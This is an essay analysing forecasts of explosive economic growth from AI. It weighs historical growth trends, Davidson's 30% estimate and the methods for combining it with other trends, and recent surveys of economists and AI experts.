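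Trammell and Korinek consider a hard limit on growth unlikely in the near future. Natural resources receive less than 5% of income, and that share is not noticeably rising. Humanity uses less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight delivers to the Earth's surface. If energy use grew in step with output, it would take at least 32 years to match the energy from sunlight at 30% annual growth. So the supply of energy allows a period of explosive growth, but not a long one unless each unit of output comes to need much less energy.

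Even a small resource share can affect whether growth keeps accelerating. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, long-run growth equals the growth rate of technology divided by the share of output that goes to inputs that cannot be accumulated. If technology improved by 1% a year, automation that lowered that share from 67% to 5% would raise growth from 1.5% to 20%. The economy would then grow exponentially, at a rate below the 30% threshold. Growth would accelerate further only if the richer economy also improved technology faster.

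The need for experiments could prevent AI from bringing back the older trend. Benjamin Jones points out that new theories need new facts, and an AI that needed a larger particle collider to decide between its theories would have to wait years for one. More machines don't always help with existing technology either. Self-driving cars replace drivers, but doubling their number in a city would increase congestion rather than speed up journeys. Trammell and Korinek note that useful research may also need information from ordinary economic activity, such as how products perform in use. If so, even a huge number of virtual researchers would eventually have to wait for the economy to catch up.

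Davidson replies that much growth is possible without new inventions. Average world income is about $10,000 a year, and some people already consume $1 million. Raising everyone to that level would take 18 years at 30% growth. Jones objects that poor countries are mostly poor because of problems such as corruption and weak property rights, which AI would not obviously solve. Davidson answers that poor countries also lack skilled workers and that AI could supply them, but this addresses only part of the problem. Still, his example shows that slow experiments limit research more than they limit output in the first decade or two.

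Demand could also slow growth. People who became rich very quickly might work less, or spend their money on things they value for being handmade. Hammond observes that the rich still have only 24 hours a day to consume. People value each additional unit of a product less, so AI would have to keep creating new things they want. Davidson suggests much longer lives as an example of something people would keep paying for.

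Governments may be the most likely obstacle. Airline owners and pilots would resist a technology that made aircraft worthless, and Jones notes that governments struggle to protect displaced workers even at ordinary growth rates. Erdil and Besiroglu still think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth, because the economic and military rewards would be so large. They note that England banned the export of many machines and the emigration of skilled workers from the 1780s to the 1840s, but smugglers took both abroad until Parliament repealed the bans.

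That example is only partly relevant, because England was trying to keep its technology from other countries, whereas a government worried about AI would restrict its use at home. Davidson makes a better argument, that one country allowing full automation could be enough, since its economy would soon outgrow the others or they would follow its example. But that country would also need chips and materials from elsewhere. Davidson thinks there is a less than 50% chance that some bottleneck of this general kind prevents 30% growth, but says he has spent very little time on the question. Jones considers a decade of 30% growth more plausible than sustained growth at that rate.

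### A trend chosen for its cause

The case for using the older record rests on the claim that AI could act as accumulable labor, so the result is mostly an inside view. It also rests on history, because a past period in which labor was accumulable gives some evidence about a future one. Davidson describes this as a claim that "this time will be the same". But the world has left that condition only once, and economists proposed the mechanism after seeing the growth record it was meant to explain.

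Much less of the long trend would carry over to an economy with AI workers than its supporters might hope. Roodman's scale effect describes an economy in which new workers take about 20 years to grow up and land limits production, whereas factories could build AI workers in months. Growth might therefore accelerate much faster than in the past, or bottlenecks that farmers never faced might stop it early. The fitted date of 2047 deserves no special weight either, because the trend's return would depend on when AI could replace labor. At most, the historical record supports the claim that growth tends to accelerate when more output brings more labor.

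Forecasters who distrust every proposed mechanism for growth can't cite the demographic transition as a reason to dismiss the long-run record, or AI as a reason to expect the older trend to return. They also have no explanation of the 2% trend from which to predict how long it will last. Davidson calls their view the "ignorance story", in which growth might rise a great deal again because it has done so before, for reasons nobody fully understands.

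Jones objects to the version of this view that relies on a past tenfold rise in growth, because the multiple depends on the earlier rate. The rise to 3% was tenfold if earlier growth was 0.3%, a hundredfold if it was 0.03%, and infinite if it was zero. The record clearly shows an increase of about 3 percentage points, far less than the 27 needed to reach 30%. Davidson replies that the same reasoning would have ruled out 3% growth in 1600. This reply shows that explosive growth can't be ruled out on these grounds, but it doesn't make a tenfold rise likely, and someone with no theory of growth has little basis for assigning a particular probability.

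For everyone else, the choice of trend becomes partly a forecast about AI. The 2% trend describes a world in which people remain necessary for most work, and the long trend describes, at most, a world in which AI can replace them. The probability of explosive growth this century is then approximately

chance that such AI arrives in time × chance that it causes explosive growth

plus a small amount for explosive growth from other causes. Davidson puts the first number above 30% and the second above one-third, so the product is above 10%. If the second number is one-third, a forecaster who gives AI of this kind a 10% chance of arriving in time gets about 3%, and one who gives it a 90% chance gets 30%. These two could agree on every figure in the historical record.

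## How forecasters have chosen or combined trends

Some forecasters who have published a probability of explosive growth gave each historical trend a weight. Others based their estimate on beliefs about AI and used history mainly to check whether that estimate was reasonable. Few simply extended one trend.

### Averaging two trends

The simplest way to combine trends is to weight each one's probability by the chance that it is the right guide. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% weight to a trend that makes explosive growth by 2100 95% likely, and 80% to one that makes it almost impossible. The combined probability is

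0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.19

or 19%. The weights determine nearly all of this result. Raising the 95% to 99.9% moves the answer only to 20%, and raising the zero to 1% adds less than a percentage point, but halving the weight on the first trend halves the answer. So figures like Roodman's 10⁻⁶⁹ hardly matter to anyone who is unsure which trend to use.

The forecaster has to average probabilities rather than growth rates. Averaging growth rates of 30% and 2%, with the same weights of 20% and 80%, gives 7.6% a year, which matches neither trend. Averaging the probabilities keeps the median forecast at ordinary growth but makes the top tenth of outcomes explosive. Roodman uses the long trend in much this way, to give extreme outcomes more probability in a conventional forecast rather than to replace it.

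Another method is to average the logarithms of the odds. If the second trend gives a probability of 1%, ordinary averaging yields about 20% and this method about 4%. If the second trend gives 10⁻¹³⁷, the figure from the bell curve fitted to the 2018 expert survey, averaging log odds yields about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. One overconfident model then almost entirely determines the result, even though the other trend has 20% of the weight. Ordinary averaging is safer in this case because the extreme figures come from the tails of fitted curves, which nobody has been able to test.

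The weights should also change as evidence comes in. Davidson reports that Roodman's equation gives a 70% chance of explosive growth by 2050. If growth is still ordinary in 2050, the long trend will have given that outcome a 30% chance, while the modern trend will have given it nearly 100%. The 20% weight on the long trend then falls to

(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.07

and the chance of explosive growth by 2100 falls from 19% to about 6%.

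Davidson suggests relying on the modern record for the near future and giving the long record more weight after that. This is harder to justify than it looks, because a trend that is the right guide to 2100 should also be the right guide to 2030. Constant weights already produce cautious near-term forecasts. Roodman's equation gives a 10% chance of explosive growth by 2034 and a 90% chance by 2065, and giving that equation a constant 20% weight reduces these to 2% and 18%.

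Changing the weights makes more sense if the economy follows the modern trend now but could switch to the long trend. The weight on the long trend at each date is then the chance that the switch has happened by that date. Estimating that chance takes evidence about what would cause a switch, and growth records alone contain little of it.

### How Davidson reached 30%

Based on the two growth records alone, Davidson would neither rule out explosive growth by 2100 nor confidently expect it, a view he calls the ignorance story. He argues that ruling out an explosion means rejecting every theory that makes one plausible, which is hard to do from ignorance.

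He did not turn this attitude into a number. His own estimate begins with the chance that someone develops a "virtual worker" by 2080, meaning AI that can do any task a top human worker could do remotely. The deadline is 2080 because growth might take a couple of decades to build up. He combined three sources:

0.7 × 50% + 0.15 × 45% + 0.15 × 15% ≈ 44%

which he rounds to 45%. The 50% is his reading of Ajeya Cotra's model of when the computing power for transformative AI will become affordable. Cotra's own best guess was about 70%, but Davidson was more doubtful about the routes to early success. The 45% comes from a 2017 survey of AI researchers, and the 15% from his own earlier study of how long comparable developments took.

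Davidson then estimates the chance that such AI would cause explosive growth. He starts with the 80% weight he gives to theories in which new ideas are the main source of growth. He raises this to 90% because several other theories also imply explosive growth, then lowers it to 80% because all of them might fail in an economy that no longer needs human labor. He also allows a 25% chance that an unforeseen bottleneck prevents explosive growth. The result is 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%, though he says he would have guessed about 75% without breaking the question into steps.

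He adds a 2% chance of explosive growth in a world without virtual workers:

0.45 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.02 ≈ 0.28

Rounded, this is his 30%. The same steps give probabilities for milder outcomes, all defined by growth in world output per person.

| Outcome this century | Annual growth per person | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Explosive growth | Above 30% for more than 10 years | 30% |
| Significant increase | Above 5% for more than 20 years | 8% |
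| Steady growth | Average of 1.5% to 5% | 25% |
| Slowing growth | Average below 1.5% | 40% |

The total is 103% because of rounding. Slowing growth, which neither historical trend predicts, is the most likely outcome because Davidson gives about 75% weight to semi-endogenous theory, in which growth fades as population growth does.

He warns that on another day he might have put the probability of explosive growth as low as 15% or as high as 60%. The only conclusion he considers robust is that explosive, steady and slowing growth each deserve a probability above 10%. If the other steps stay the same, a 15% probability of explosive growth requires a 22% chance of a virtual worker by 2080, and 60% requires near-certainty. The range therefore covers most reasonable opinions about AI timing, even among people who agree about the economics.

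The ignorance story directly affects only the 2% probability of a growth explosion without virtual workers. Davidson compares today's forecasters to economists in 1600, who would probably not have imagined the causes of the industrial revolution. He says 5% to 10% could also be reasonable. Using 10% would raise the total probability only to about 33%, because the formula applies that figure only to scenarios without virtual workers.

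### Which of his inputs are out of date

All three of Davidson's sources on AI timing are now old. In 2022, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. The 2017 survey has a much larger successor, which covered 2,778 AI researchers. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that these researchers' median date for AI outperforming people at all tasks was 2047. Such dates are unreliable, since the 2017 survey implied a probability of either about 30% or about 60% by 2080, depending on how the question was worded. Davidson meant his historical estimate of 15% as a starting point to be revised using evidence about AI itself, so it deserves little weight today.

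More recent forecasts have also underestimated the speed of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. Todd himself had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

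Todd found that the general public and superforecasters (people with exceptional records at predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI researchers underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

Replacing Davidson's 45% with 80% would give a 48% chance of explosive growth, and 90% would give 54%. These are substitutions into his formula, not his current views. With these higher values, the result also depends more on the rest of the formula, including the chance of a bottleneck, which Davidson says he had researched very little.

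Todd's results do not help much with that part. He notes that he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and that there have been none. The large forecasting errors were about AI's capabilities and revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic reached $100 billion of annualised revenue by July 2026, whereas superforecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. But $100 billion is less than a thousandth of world output, so even another doubling would directly add less than 0.1 percentage points to world growth. Faster AI progress is therefore a reason to expect a virtual worker sooner, but it does not yet show how one would affect growth.

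### Using history to support a forecast about AI

Karnofsky bases his case for explosive growth mainly on growth theory and on what AI might do. In Cold Takes, he uses the long-run growth record more narrowly, partly to support the claim that a feedback loop between output and ideas can accelerate growth, though he thinks the theoretical case for that claim would stand without the record.

The historical record is also evidence against the objection that powerful AI this century would break a pattern of constant growth and so needs exceptional evidence. A few sudden jumps in growth would counter this objection almost as well as smooth acceleration, because either would show that the present growth rate isn't permanent. Most of the doubts about ancient data therefore don't undermine this argument. But the argument only lowers the burden of proof and doesn't imply any particular probability.

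Tamay Besiroglu, who wrote a review with Ege Erdil of the arguments for explosive growth, is much more confident. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, he says research-based growth theories explain both the earlier acceleration in growth and the steady growth since.

He suspects that economists treat growth of 2% to 3% almost as a physical law because the best data come from the past 50 years. He also complains that they won't consider what would happen if AI could replace most workers. Yet he concedes that economists have nearly always been right to doubt claims that a new technology would transform growth. He also concedes that past accelerations eventually stalled, which is a reason to expect limits that nobody has identified.

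Besiroglu puts the chance of explosive growth at about 75% if AI can replace most workers. Without assuming such AI, he puts the overall chance of very high growth this century at close to 80%. If both figures refer to the same event, they conflict, because an overall chance above 75% would require explosive growth to be more likely without such AI than with it. He may have meant a lower threshold by "very high growth".

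According to Karger and colleagues' summary, Besiroglu's review with Erdil gave roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if such AI arrives. Besiroglu's conditional estimate is therefore between a half and three-quarters, and the exact figure shouldn't carry much weight.

Forecasters can be confident of explosive growth without believing that AI will arrive soon. Dwarkesh Podcast introduces Erdil and Besiroglu as convinced that explosive growth is coming, although they expect the decisive advances in AI only in 2045 or later. By the time of the episode, they had co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, so they have a commercial interest in the question.

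Potlogea and Ho both used to work at Epoch AI, where building the GATE simulation changed their views. In the simulation, tasks that AI can't do held back growth less than the two had expected. Adding further obstacles also had less effect than they expected, and they worried that adding still more would just force the model to give a plausible-looking answer.

Critics faulted GATE from opposite sides, some for leaving out slow adoption, robotics and market power, and others for leaving out AI that rapidly improves its own software. GATE also leaves out general technological progress. Potlogea and Ho concluded that anyone who gives explosive growth this century a chance below 1% or above 99% is probably miscalibrated.

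That conclusion doesn't require much trust in the simulation, whose forecasts for 2027 they reject. It counts against treating the probabilities from Roodman's fitted curve or the 2018 survey's bell curve as beliefs. But it allows anything from 2% to 98%, so a forecaster can't use it to decide whether to give the long trend a weight of 5% or 50%.

### Economists who stay near two percent

In *The Great Inflection?*, the economist Matt Clancy and Besiroglu debated whether AI that can do most human cognitive work would cause growth to depart from historical rates. Clancy calls himself the sceptic of the two in *Does Advanced AI Lead to 10x Faster Economic Growth?*, but he still thinks sufficiently advanced AI would probably make growth somewhat faster. Forecasters can therefore give the modern record a lot of weight without predicting exactly 2% growth.

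Most economists in the best recent survey take a similar position. Karger and colleagues ran the survey for the Forecasting Research Institute from October 2025 to February 2026. They analysed answers from 69 economists, 52 AI experts (staff of AI companies and policy researchers), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents forecast growth in total American output, first with no set assumption about AI and then assuming rapid AI progress.

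In the rapid scenario, by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, is as reliable as today's workers, and costs no more. Robots can help in any home or factory. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance, and superforecasters gave it 12.6%.

| Group | Growth in 2045–2049 (% a year) | With rapid AI progress | 90th percentile with rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 3.5 | 7.0 |
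| AI experts | 3.0 | 5.3 | 9.3 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| General public | 2.8 | 4.5 | 7.1 |

The economists' 2.5% forecast is close to the frontier trend once population growth is taken out. It is higher than the two long-range forecasts that Karger and colleagues use for comparison, 1.3% and 1.6%, so it isn't particularly cautious. But even with rapid AI progress, the economists' median forecast is below the 4.06% that the American economy averaged from 1951 to 1973.

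Their most common reason is that technologies spread slowly. They mention electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to affect productivity. They also mention trade wars, climate change, an ageing population, lower immigration and shortages of energy, chips and data centers. In the rapid scenario, some add that mass job losses, unrest or a catastrophe caused by AI could reduce growth.

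The survey is better evidence about explosive growth than the 2018 one because its respondents forecast average growth over five years instead of ninety, so a burst of growth in the late 2040s would show up clearly. But respondents again gave no percentile above the 90th, and the combined distributions cut off growth at 10% a year, although some experts forecast much more. The survey therefore can't show how much probability economists give to growth of 30%.

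Only about 3% of the experts Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey, and the economists who did were younger and less cited than those invited. Reweighting the economists by experience and location made little difference. Participants spent about eight hours on the survey on average, so their answers probably reflect real thought.

Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about the economic effects of very capable AI explained more of the variation in their survey's long-run forecasts than disagreement about how fast AI will improve. They attribute the opposite view to the economist Tom Cunningham, that forecasters mostly agree about economics and disagree about the speed of AI progress. If the survey is right, most forecasters would not choose the same trend even if they agreed on when very capable AI will arrive. However, in the survey's scenario AI surpasses people at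 most tasks, not all, and respondents may have imagined different exceptions, so some of the apparent disagreement about economics could be disagreement about AI's abilities.

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 estimates of how much AI would add to annual growth, and most also imply growth near the modern trend. Twelve are between 0.07 and 2.8 percentage points. The others are 18%, from a scenario by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which AI automates all work within 20 years, and 30%, from GATE. The estimates aren't fully comparable, because some measure productivity and others output, and the 18% is total growth, not an addition to growth. Erdil, who helped build GATE, said he did not expect American growth to average 30% over the next ten years.

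The low estimates usually add an effect for AI to existing growth, so they include the modern trend. Daron Acemoglu, for example, assumes that AI could affect 20% of tasks and that automating 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks, will be profitable within ten years. With labor savings of 27% on each task, he estimates that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.71% over the decade, or about 0.07 percentage points a year.

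Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula but interpreted the evidence for its inputs differently, and their median estimate is almost ten times as high, at 0.68 percentage points a year. They also took an outside view, comparing AI with earlier technologies. AI would add 1.3 points a year if it matches electricity in Europe in the 1920s, and 0.8 if it matches American digital technology around 2000. They still had to choose a reference class, but they chose among technologies instead of periods of history.

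Such methods can't produce explosive growth. Acemoglu's formula fixes the share of tasks that AI takes over, and the Penn Wharton Budget Model, whose estimate of 0.15 points is also in the collection, leaves out new products. Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Korinek do let AI speed up innovation, which alone adds a percentage point to their growth estimate. The low estimates are therefore reasonable evidence about a decade of limited automation, but very weak evidence about growth in 2100.

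### Are the reasons consistent?

Forecasters justify the weight they give each historical trend by how closely its period resembles the future, how long the record is, how good the data are, how far ahead they are forecasting, and what caused the growth. These criteria are all sensible, but forecasters don't always apply them evenly.

As long as people do most of the work, the economy will resemble that of the years since 1900 more than that of earlier periods, which is a reason to use the trend since 1900. That reason is much weaker in the rapid scenario, where the economy would differ greatly from that of any past century. An economist who still expects 3.5% growth in that scenario needs another reason, such as that AI can't do some tasks.

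A longer record contains more changes in growth, but few forecasters prefer a record just because it is long. Even Roodman prefers to leave out data from before 10,000 BCE, when growth may have worked differently. By the same reasoning, a forecaster could use only data from after the demographic transition, unless AI is about to reverse the transition's effects. The long record is most useful for estimating how often growth changes, which does not require the same equation to hold for the whole period.

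Poor data are a reason to be unsure about growth before 1500, but they aren't evidence that it was steady. A forecaster who discards the ancient figures should have a wider range of forecasts, not more confidence in 2%. Supporters of acceleration have a similar problem. Besiroglu concedes that the population data aren't very good, yet he counts their match with his preferred theories as evidence for those theories. The large rise in growth since the 18th century supports them, but it also fits a step change.

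The best reason for choosing a trend is what caused it, because knowing the cause helps forecasters judge when the trend should apply. But forecasters who reason from causes can easily count the same evidence twice. Davidson's 80% weight on idea-based theories is already based partly on how well they explain the long record. Averaging his 28% equally with a 95% forecast from the long trend would give about 62%, but it would count that record twice.

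Forecasters who explain a trend by its cause also have to accept that cause's unwelcome implications. If growth in the number of researchers produced the 2% trend, slower population growth should reduce it unless AI makes up the difference. Davidson's 40% probability of slowing growth is consistent with this, but extending 2% growth to 2100 without any contribution from AI is not.

The economists' argument about slow adoption is a good reason to expect ordinary growth before 2030, but it should matter much less by the late 2040s, when the AI in the rapid scenario would have existed for at least 15 years. If slow adoption were the main obstacle, forecasts for that scenario should rise considerably between the two periods. The economists' median rises only from 3.3% to 3.5%, while the AI experts' rises from 3.7% to 5.3%. Most of the economists' caution about the 2040s must therefore come from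 lasting obstacles or from the weight they give to the historical average.
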